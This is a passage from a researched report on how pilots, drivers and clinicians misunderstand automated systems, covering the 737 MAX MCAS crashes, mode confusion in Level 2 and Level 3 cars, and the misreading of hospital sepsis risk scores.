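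Four months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines 302 failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. It read 74.5 degrees, while the right one read 15.3. The stick shaker started, and once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew partly reversed the trim and then switched off the stabilizer motor, about 35 seconds after the first push. They acted much faster than either Lion Air crew and did what the bulletin called for.

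The switches that stop MCAS also disable the pilots' electric trim. The crew had cut the power while the stabilizer was still well out of position, at about 2.3 units, and could now move it only by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and as the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed, the increasing load on the stabilizer made the wheel harder to turn. The crew reported that manual trim was not working. The recorder later shows two brief electric trim inputs, which means the crew had restored the power. MCAS then pushed the nose down one last time. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

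The investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions contributed to the accident. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the accident to the repeated nose-down commands that the false sensor reading had triggered. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but objected to the suggestion that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered, and that the report neglected the pilots' failure to reduce thrust and control their speed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions and to how the two pilots worked together.

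These positions conflict less than they seem to. Ethiopia's investigators explain why the crew were in danger, and the NTSB and the BEA explain why they did not recover. Neither of the latter accounts shows that the warning had given pilots an adequate mental model. The crew had the procedure but not the model that explained the order of its steps. The FAA's directive mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the control forces before switching it off. A pilot who understood the mechanism would have known that this was necessary, because the stabilizer would stay where it was when the power was cut, and higher speed would make the problem worse.

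The bulletin probably helped this crew choose the right switches quickly, but that was not enough to prevent the accident. This case can't show how much disclosure improves the odds in general, because only three crews are known to have faced this failure in airline service, and only one of them had been warned. A bulletin issued after a crash was also not a fair substitute for a manual entry combined with simulator practice. The pilots read it, if at all, on paper or a tablet, and they had never felt a trim wheel that would not turn.

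### Designing for pilots who do not respond in time

The official reviews mainly faulted the aircraft. In September 2019, the NTSB found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on any of the three flights. It recommended that manufacturers, when predicting how pilots will respond to a failure, consider every alert and indication the failure would produce.

The following month, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached a similar view. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel questioned whether long-standing estimates of how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures suited modern aircraft, where one fault may set off several alarms at once. Its chairman, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication helped explain why nobody had dealt with the consequences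 of changing MCAS from a "relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one. The panel also found that the rules for approving changes to an existing design worked well for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or human factors.

JATR recommended designs that remove hazards and rely as little as possible on pilots to contain them. This goes further than disclosure, because one bad sensor could still have put the aircraft into a dive even if the manual had described MCAS perfectly.

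The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and did not clear it to fly again until 18 November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It can move the stabilizer only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to hold the nose up with the column alone. Another monitor detects and stops false stabilizer commands from the flight control computers. The AOA DISAGREE message now works on every MAX. Boeing said in 2019 that these software changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from recurring.

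The FAA required that safe flight after a stabilizer system failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This reversed the reasoning behind leaving MCAS out of the manuals, which treated the hazard as acceptable because the crew would respond promptly. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency checklists and updated its manuals. The FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, which eliminated the savings that Level B training was meant to provide.

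The redesign, the documentation and the training arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the MAX's later record how much each contributed. The redesign has the clearest effect on this failure, because it keeps MCAS from repeatedly pushing the nose down even if the crew has forgotten everything about the system.

### New duties and a criminal case

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information. This includes information about any system that, like MCAS, can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The requirement addresses the failure in which the FAA's training evaluators worked from an outdated description of MCAS. Whether pilots learn of such a system still depends on what the FAA requires the manufacturer to put in the manual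 and the training.

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing over the same failure, alleging a conspiracy to defraud the FAA's training evaluators. It agreed to defer the prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Later that year, prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud. They relied partly on messages from November 2016 in which he described MCAS behaving erratically in a simulator and wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him MCAS had been expanded. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

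The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove Forkner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It doesn't contradict Boeing's admission that the evaluators had been misinformed. If the defence's account is true, up-to-date information about MCAS had failed to reach Forkner too, and he had an outdated picture of what it did when he asked to take it out of the manual.

The case against Boeing continued after the case against its employee ended. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement under which Boeing would avoid prosecution in exchange for further payments and safety spending. Relatives of the victims objected. In November 2025 the judge criticised the agreement but granted the government's request to dismiss the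 charge.

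## Can drivers tell whether the car is steering itself?

Drivers often can't tell whether the car is steering itself. A Level 2 system shows its state on the dashboard, so drivers have more information than the 737 MAX pilots had about MCAS. But the automated steering can stop while the car keeps controlling its speed, and the only sign may be a symbol that changes colour. Other drivers know which system is on but misunderstand what they still have to do themselves.

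### The states of a Level 2 system

Level 2 assistance combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in its lane. Names and details vary between carmakers, but most systems have these states:

| State | Does the car control speed? | Does the car steer? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No | No |
| Ready | No | No |
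| Speed control only | Yes | No |
| Speed and steering | Yes | Yes |
| Steering paused | Yes | No, but it may resume by itself |
| Overridden with the accelerator | The driver sets the speed, and the car may not brake | Often yes |

A pause in automatic steering is an indirect mode change. A worn lane marking or a tight bend can cause it, and the steering may resume without any action by the driver.

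The pause is easy to miss because the car at first behaves as before. It still keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and on a straight road it keeps going roughly straight. At 80 km/h, a car pointing half a degree off the direction of its lane moves sideways at about 19 centimetres per second, so it takes about five seconds to drift a metre. Pilots overlooked VNAV ALT in level flight for much the same reason.

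### What the manuals say and what the car does

*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reports a road study using a Volvo XC90 with Pilot Assist, a typical Level 2 system. When the car could not detect the lane markings, it could not steer but kept controlling its speed. According to Volvo's owner's manual, a steering-wheel symbol turns from green to grey when this happens, and the wheel may vibrate slightly. Whether this counts as a silent disengagement, in which a function stops without a signal the driver is likely to notice, depends on where the driver is looking and how strong the vibration is.

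The BMW 740d is more complicated. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) compares the owner's manual with the car's behaviour in tests by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on roads around Düsseldorf. The car's Assisted Driving Mode adds steering to a speed function called Distance Control. The steering works only if the lane is wide enough, the curves are gentle enough, the car is near the middle of its lane and the driver's hands are on the wheel. Distance Control needs none of these, so it can keep running without the steering. When the test car was close to the lane markings, the steering would not switch on until the driver returned to the centre and held the wheel.

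According to the manual, green lights on the steering wheel rim show that the car is steering. The testers had enabled this option, but the rim lit up only to prompt the driver to take over.

The testers also misread how the hands-free version of the mode starts. It began only when the driver let go of the wheel after a small dashboard message showed that it was ready. The testers thought it would switch on by itself, because the manual says that the car offers it automatically once the conditions are right. Letting go of the wheel therefore starts hands-free driving when the message is showing, but breaches the operating conditions when it is not.

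### Reading the display

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, tested whether people could read a Level 2 display. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, and half of them first received a short introduction to the symbols. Most could tell when the cruise control had adjusted the speed or detected a car ahead. Most of those without the introduction struggled to tell when the lane centring was inactive. The conditions were favourable, because the volunteers did not have to drive and knew they would be asked about the display.

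Drivers on real roads have also lost track of which mode the car was in. Van der Ploeg and colleagues summarise three studies of the Tesla Model S, including the two described here. Endsley (2017) recorded her own experience over six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The automation lever was directly below the turn signal lever, so the car sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes. Banks and colleagues (2018) found that drivers often thought the system was in one mode when it was in another, even though they were alert and wanted to stay in control.

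In the third study, by Wilson and colleagues (2020), some participants thought the car was steering when only the cruise control was on, or when no automation was on. They tended to discover the mistake when the car did something unexpected or a researcher prompted them. One man realized the car was not steering itself because he was having to keep it in the lane, and only then saw that the large blue symbol was missing from the dashboard. Kim and colleagues note that drivers in this study also missed an unintended deactivation even though a sound accompanied the visual signal.

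TNO has tried to measure the clarity of displays directly. In *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs*, Souman, Post and colleagues (2023) present a nine-item questionnaire on whether the information from the car is clear and unambiguous. They report that it distinguished clear displays from unclear ones with 23 participants. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, moved the test to a driving simulator and added displays of intermediate quality. But the questionnaire measures how clear a display seems to the driver, so someone who confidently misreads a symbol will still give it a good score.

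### Two levels in one car

Some cars also offer Level 3 automation, which drives the car by itself in limited conditions. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. Drivers of these cars have to know whether the system currently steering needs supervision.

Kim and colleagues studied this with 16 drivers on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. The Volvo had a real Level 2 system. Its Level 3 system was an experimenter hidden in the back seat, who drove the car with controls the participant could not see. The test leader explained both systems beforehand, and each participant then drove for about 45 minutes. Several kinds of error recurred:

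- Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, on 11 occasions in total.
- Three switched Level 2 off without meaning to, by pressing a pedal. They noticed only after some time and did not understand why it had happened.
- Three did not know which mode they were in when Level 3 ended. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, but it returned to manual driving.
- Drivers made 19 attempts to start Level 3 where it was unavailable. The text of the study attributes these to four drivers and a table to 15.

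The return to manual driving is potentially the most dangerous of these, because a driver who expects Level 2 may leave the steering to a car that has stopped steering. This also happens outside the experiment. The BMW went from Level 2 to Level 3 and then to manual driving, and its manual did not make clear which mode would follow.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, reanalysed the same drives and counted 64 errors. Of these, 25 were cases of mode confusion, spread over eight drivers. Each driver had used two displays, an older one and one designed to explain the driver's responsibilities better. The older display produced 10 cases of mode confusion and the newer one 15. These counts give no sign that the older display caused the confusion, though a sample of 16 drivers is too small to show that the newer one was worse.

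Some of these errors are more serious than others. The count includes drivers who kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, which was allowed and safe. Two other drivers responded to a request to take over by gripping the wheel, but this car required them to press two buttons. They thought they had not been holding the wheel properly, and did not realise that they still had to take control.

The BMW has a different rule, which confused one of TNO's own test drivers. In Level 3, the car does not respond to the pedals unless the driver is holding the wheel firmly. The driver had switched on Level 3 in slow traffic when, a few seconds later, the cars ahead sped up and his car prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the wheel only lightly, and the car did not respond. "I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" he said.

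In Distance Control, by contrast, pressing the same pedal overrides the system immediately. The pedal's effect depends on the mode, and the vertical speed wheel misled the MD-88 captain for the same reason. TNO tested one car with a few of its own staff, so the test can show that the pedal can mislead drivers, but not how many owners it would mislead.

Drivers also cannot see most of the reasons Level 3 might end. The manual lists more than 30 conditions for Level 3 to work, including a dry road, mobile phone reception, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves. As the test car approached roadworks, its display showed that the system would end soon, but not how soon. The driver happened to be watching the road and took over promptly.

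### Confusion about the driver's job

A driver who takes his hands off the wheel in Level 2 may think that Level 3 is on, or he may know that Level 2 is on but believe that it allows hands-free driving. The first mistake is about the car's state and the second is about the driver's role, but they look the same to an observer. Kim and colleagues add a third possibility, that the driver was testing the system, and in two of the 11 cases the driver's hands were hovering beside the wheel.

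Most of the confusion in Gothenburg seems to have concerned the driver's role. Novakazi and colleagues traced 24 of the 25 cases to a poor understanding of what each system was for. One driver who switched back and forth between the two systems said he was trying to work out how they differed. Another thought he was fully responsible at all times, including in Level 3. A clearer symbol would not have corrected him, because he could have understood it and still believed this.

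The display had little influence in a larger study too. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) showed different displays to 1,080 people who had used Level 2 systems. The choice of display had no significant effect on whether people understood who was controlling the speed and who was steering, and their answers varied widely. The participants answered online, so the study measured what they understood a display to mean, not whether they would notice it while driving.

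*Who is driving* (de Goede, Cleij and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, distinguishes two kinds of mode confusion. In general mode confusion, a person does not understand how the system works or what he should do. In transient mode confusion, he does not know whether it is on. Researchers can separate the two by asking about each. The SWOV researchers paused a virtual-reality driving simulation and asked participants which mode was active. A German study of hands-free Level 2 driving, published by the carmakers' association VDA, also treats mode confusion as a separate concern from inattention, misuse and the time a driver needs to get his hands back to the wheel.

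The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 academic studies of Level 2 systems published since 2017. It concluded that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and the systems' capabilities, and often overestimated how well a system would handle bad weather and complex traffic. Much of this evidence therefore concerns over-trust rather than mode confusion. The review also warns against applying its findings too readily to newer systems that start manoeuvres such as lane changes themselves.

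Some drivers don't know which functions their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 US drivers whose cars were from model year 2021 or later and were models that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Of these drivers, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance. Drivers were wrong about lane keeping more often, but slightly more of them were very or fully sure of their answer about it (77.5%, against 73.4% for cruise control).

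Experience seems to matter. Drivers who were right and confident mostly said that they had used the function, while those who were wrong and doubtful tended to say that they had never tried it or had no information about it. Every car in the survey was supposed to have both functions, so the survey could detect drivers who thought their car lacked a function it had. It could not detect the more dangerous mistake of counting on steering assistance that the car lacks. Its accuracy also depends on a catalogue of standard equipment, since nobody inspected the cars.

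### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, combines cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, and the car went straight through at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose occupants were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

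McGee had his foot on the accelerator. In a Tesla, this overrides the cruise control's speed, and the cruise control does not brake while the pedal is pressed. The car can still steer itself, so a driver may feel it following the road and assume that Autopilot is still controlling everything.

McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. If so, he knew Autopilot was on but misunderstood what it would do while he pressed the accelerator. The thrust levers on Asiana 214 could mislead pilots in a similar way.

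Like the Asiana crew, he gave his account afterwards and had an interest in sharing the blame with the manufacturer. He was also looking for a phone, and a driver who knew about the pedal might have done the same and forgotten where his foot was. The car's data can show how hard he pressed the pedal, but not whether he did not know about it or forgot where his foot was.

The victims' side sued Tesla, and on 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal. It argued that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it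 on roads it was not designed for. The jury assigned legal responsibility for the design and the warnings, and did not have to decide exactly what McGee thought the car was doing.

### BlueCruise, Autopilot and the last second

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on approved highways while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. In early 2024, Mustang Mach-Es using it struck stationary cars at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in all. The NTSB opened investigations into both crashes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began an inquiry into the system.

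NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for false detections. A driver could read the BlueCruise display correctly and still expect the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. But a driver who had BlueCruise on did not necessarily expect this. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with offences including driving under the influence, so impairment may instead explain why she did not react.

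NHTSA's inquiry into Autopilot gives a better idea of how often a loss of steering assistance precedes a crash. The agency opened it in 2021 after a series of collisions with stationary emergency vehicles. When it closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes and sorted 467 of them into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to respond.
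- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched Autosteer off.

The last group, almost a quarter of the 467 crashes, is the most relevant here. In these cars, turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on. A driver who nudged the wheel and then relaxed could be travelling at a steady speed with nobody steering. Tesla's system did sound a chime when Autosteer disengaged. NHTSA had to infer that these drivers had not meant to take over, and its count can't show how many drivers nudged the wheel without crashing.

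In December 2023, during the inquiry, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver's attention. NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate, after more crashes in cars that had received it.

Logs from just before a crash are easy to misread. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 of the crashes at emergency scenes and found that Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact, on average. The finding doesn't establish a motive, though some people concluded that Tesla was switching the system off so it could say Autopilot had not been active. A late disengagement would not keep a crash out of the official statistics, since NHTSA requires companies to report qualifying crashes in which the system was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash.

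Such a log does show that the car was steering itself until just before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in a second, and most drivers need longer than that to react, let alone stop. It would therefore be misleading to say that the driver was in control at impact, even though the system was off by then. But the log can't show whether he thought the car would stop, knew that it might not, or wasn't thinking about it. It may not even show whether the driver or the system ended the assistance, unless it also records the steering, the pedals and why the system switched off.

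### Rules for showing the state

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, governs Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, including EU members. It requires the car to show whether the assistance is on standby or active, and to warn drivers whose hands have been off the wheel or eyes off the road for too long. It also requires manufacturers to design against mode confusion. These rules address much of what went wrong in the road studies, but drivers may still not look at the display or not understand the state it shows.

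The BMW surprised its driver by not responding to the accelerator, but it was following UN Regulation 157. For Level 3 systems, this rule lets the pedal end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel, so that an accidental press doesn't leave the car without a driver. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could have followed the rule and still reminded the driver, by voice or another sound, to hold the wheel. They ran their tests for the Dutch transport ministry, which is considering whether to assess the interaction between driver and car when approving new vehicles. The researchers propose that inspectors use the owner's manual to map the car's states and transitions, look for points where a driver could make a mistake, and test those on the road.

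Consumer ratings go further than the law by rewarding systems that let the driver steer a little without switching off, which would make the disengagements in NHTSA's 111 crashes less likely. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, has graded assisted driving since 2020 and gives credit both for this feature and for a clear indication of the system's status. IIHS introduced ratings in 2024 that also favour shared steering but concentrate on monitoring the driver and getting his attention. Of the first 14 systems it tested, it rated 11 as poor and none as good.

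The United States has no federal standard for how a Level 2 system must show its state. A driver who changes cars may therefore have to learn new symbols and sounds, as well as new rules for what the wheel and pedals do in each mode. NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls, so it mostly acts after a design has reached the road.

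## Do clinicians know what a prediction model's score means?

Clinicians who use prediction models often can't say how the score is produced, and some have a wrong mental model of what it means, which is different from mode confusion. A driver who misreads a car's dashboard may find out within seconds, because the dashboard shows what the car is doing now. A hospital model's score is about something that may happen to a patient hours later, and a clinician who acts on the score can change whether it happens, so a false belief about the score can last a long time.

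### What the number refers to

A risk score is the number a clinical prediction model gives a patient, and it refers to a defined event within a defined time. For example, Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, scores emergency patients every hour on how likely they are to meet a definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and it is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States.

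*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) describes a model that developers fitted to data from 42,000 past hospital stays so that high scores went mostly to patients who then developed sepsis. The data included the patients' ages, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines.

Experts often disagree about who has sepsis. Developers and researchers need a definition that a computer can apply to patient records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) uses one that requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected only if someone ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspects can't count as a case, so a model that predicts sepsis under this definition is partly predicting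 what clinicians will do.

### Is a score of 37 a 37% chance?

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US medical records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk, but that the score is not an absolute probability. It looks like a percentage because it runs from 0 to 100.

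A model can rank patients well and still give misleading percentages. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. The score is a probability only if the model is also calibrated, meaning that about 30 in 100 of the patients who score 30 go on to develop sepsis.

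Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients. Even so, only 25% of the Emory patients who reached a score of 37 developed sepsis during their stay, when at least 37% should have if the score were a percentage chance of sepsis.

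A doctor who moved from Atlanta to Ann Arbor would therefore have to relearn which scores are worrying, and a doctor whose hospital changed versions of the model might have to as well. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists studies of the original model that used alert thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. Several sailors on the *John S. McCain* had a similar problem when they brought habits from a ship with different steering controls.

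Most patients above the threshold will not develop sepsis at all. At Michigan, 4.1% of the stays in the analysis involved sepsis. The threshold of 14 caught 60% of these and also flagged 17% of the stays without sepsis. In 1,000 such stays:

- 41 patients develop sepsis, of whom the model flags 25 and misses 16.
- 959 patients do not, and the model flags 163 of them.
- Of the 188 flagged patients, 25 develop sepsis. That is 13%, or about one in eight.

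The false alarms outnumber the correct ones mainly because far more patients don't have sepsis than do. These figures exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which the patient met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises that the model can't score such patients accurately.

The chance also depends on the time window. The one-in-eight figure covers the whole stay. Of the individual Michigan scores above the threshold, about one in 35 came within 12 hours of sepsis, and one in 69 came within four hours. A doctor deciding whether to go to the bedside immediately needs the four-hour figure, while one deciding whom to put on a watchlist needs the whole-stay figure.

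Tuttle and colleagues found a similar gap at three hospitals around Boston, where the model ran without showing its scores to staff. At a threshold of 25, 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, but only about 4% of individual high scores were followed by sepsis within eight hours. At the same threshold, sepsis followed in 23% of flagged patients under 34 and in 14% of those over 69.

Sepsis Watch shows the problem more directly, because its scores are percentages. Patients who score above 60% appear in red. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built and evaluated the system, report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) that only 20% of flags at that threshold were correct. A nurse who knew the cut-off and took it literally would expect at least 60% to be correct.

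It is unknown how many clinicians make this mistake, but the interviews suggest why they might. In *Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians discussed prototype displays of a score for patients at risk of deteriorating. One physician said that an "80% chance of mortality" would get a doctor's attention and mean talking to the family. That response is sensible if the probability really is 80%, but it would be a serious mistake if 80 were only a position on a scale.

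### "They don't look septic"

Some of the doctors at Duke judged the Sepsis Watch score, a forecast for the next four hours, as if it were a diagnosis. Sandhu interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight nurses there, starting four months after the system went live. The nurses watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the physician about each high-risk patient. Physicians sometimes asked why a patient was high-risk when "they don't look septic". One nurse said that doctors would not treat a patient whose vital signs were stable, even though the purpose was to act before the patient became unstable.

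The display may have added to the confusion. A black card meant that the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, and a red card meant that the patient was at high risk of meeting them soon. Both led to the same phone call, and the physicians never saw the cards.

A doctor who rejects a forecast because the patient looks well has a poor reason, but may still be right. He has information from seeing the patient that the model lacks, and four out of five red flags were false. The mistake would matter most if it led him to conclude that the model was broken and stop answering the calls.

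Other clinicians make the opposite mistake and treat a model's warning as a diagnosis. Sendak and colleagues gave staff an information sheet stating that Sepsis Watch was not a diagnostic tool, but after interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, they concluded that staff may have trusted it too much at first and adjusted with experience. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024), a study at two Brisbane hospitals, a nurse educator said that warnings naming a diagnosis could make people overlook something more obvious. She had seen colleagues become obsessed with the "fact" that a patient had sepsis when the cause was something unrelated.

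### Looking for the value that set it off

Older hospital alerts worked by thresholds. At one community hospital in the northeastern United States, a pop-up appeared when a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. Its replacement, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), learned combinations of signs from five years of records at three hospitals.

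Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses who used TREWS. All preferred it to the old alert, but most could not say how its logic differed. Many thought it was better only because it considered more measurements. Some assumed that, like the old alert, it checked whether readings had passed fixed thresholds.

Clinicians had some reason to believe that TREWS relied on thresholds. They had asked for alerts they could verify at the bedside, so the hospital's version held back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. A clinician who believed in thresholds would therefore have found an abnormal reading whenever an alert appeared. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, the threshold theory could predict quite well what the people who held it saw.

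Henry and colleagues concluded that the clinicians' limited understanding of TREWS was not a substantial barrier to using it. None of the clinicians fully understood the model, and they did not think that knowing its reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions. The interviews are good evidence about adoption at one hospital but much weaker evidence that the misunderstanding was harmless, because they measured willingness to use the system and not whether clinicians used it correctly. A familiar but false explanation might even make clinicians more willing to rely on a model.

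For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians at two Mass General Brigham hospitals that used a score called CONCERN. It shows a patient's risk of deteriorating as a green, yellow or red circle, based mainly on nurses' record-keeping, including how often they write notes and measure vital signs. Many of these clinicians also looked for a single cause, wanting to know which value had turned the circle yellow or red. In many models of this kind, no single value determines the result, so treating one as the cause would be wrong.

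A clinician who looks for the value responsible for a warning may find a harmless one and dismiss the warning, or may correct the value and expect the danger to pass. In Butler and colleagues' study, a nurse wanted to see the contributing values so that she would know to give potassium if the level was critically low. Low potassium needs treatment whatever the score. But a value can raise a score because it tends to accompany a dangerous illness, and in that case correcting the value will not cure the illness.

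Clinicians can understand a score poorly even when it doesn't come from a learned model. The Brisbane hospitals used Q-ADDS, which converts a single set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more by relatively simple rules. The threshold theory is roughly right for Q-ADDS. Yet nurses there who had received training complained that nobody at the hospital seemed to understand how it produced its scores.

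### Asthma and pneumonia

A low score can mean that a patient is at low risk if he receives the care that similar patients usually received in the past, so he may not be safe without that care.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example, which comes from a project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it came from the care these patients received. Doctors knew they were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

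To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the pneumonia patients with asthma died after intensive care, and 10% of those without asthma died after ordinary care. A model fitted to these records would correctly predict a lower risk for the patients with asthma. A doctor who sent them home because of this prediction would remove the intensive care that had kept their death rate at 5%. Perhaps 20% would die at home, but the records couldn't show this because hardly any such patients had gone home.

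The model's forecast is accurate as long as nobody acts on it in this way. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients also went to intensive care. The researchers had a more accurate model, a neural network, but decided it was too risky to use on patients. They could read the asthma rule in the simpler model, and had to assume the network had learned the same pattern and perhaps others they couldn't see.

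A sepsis score could mislead in the same way. If doctors promptly give antibiotics to patients with a certain infection and the drugs work, the records will show few cases of sepsis among those patients. A low score would then be a poor reason to withhold the antibiotics.

The interviews offer only indirect evidence that clinicians misread low scores like this. Several nurses in Brisbane had seen staff fail to act on their own suspicions because the score was below the response threshold. One nurse consultant often had to tell her staff that they could call the emergency team anyway. These staff seem to have taken a low score to mean they could wait, but Blythe and colleagues attribute their inaction to rigid protocols as well as to the score. A more cautious physician in Butler and colleagues' study would not use a score to monitor whether his treatment was working. He asked, "How does it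 know what I did?" because he was unsure whether the model took the treatment into account.

### When the score repeats the doctor's suspicion

One emergency physician at Duke told Sandhu that every time he ordered blood cultures, Sepsis Watch flagged the patient about an hour later. He took this to mean that the model gave cultures too much weight. He had ordered them because he was already considering infection, so the alert told him little new. Nobody checked his explanation against the model, but the delay is consistent with the model's hourly updates.

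A score that rises because a doctor ordered a test should not make that doctor more confident, but it easily can, because the score seems to come from an independent observer. CONCERN posed a similar risk because its colour-coded score depended on nurses' record-keeping. Some nurses said they had changed how they kept records, or would change it, to make the colour match their own impression of a patient. One said that a red score could serve as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A doctor who heard that the nurse was worried and that the score was red might count the same worry twice. Some physicians understood that the score reflected nurses' concerns and liked this, because they had learned to trust those concerns.

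The same problem affected the original Epic model, released in 2018. It used antibiotics as predictors, and doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 patients or stays and gave the model an AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance.

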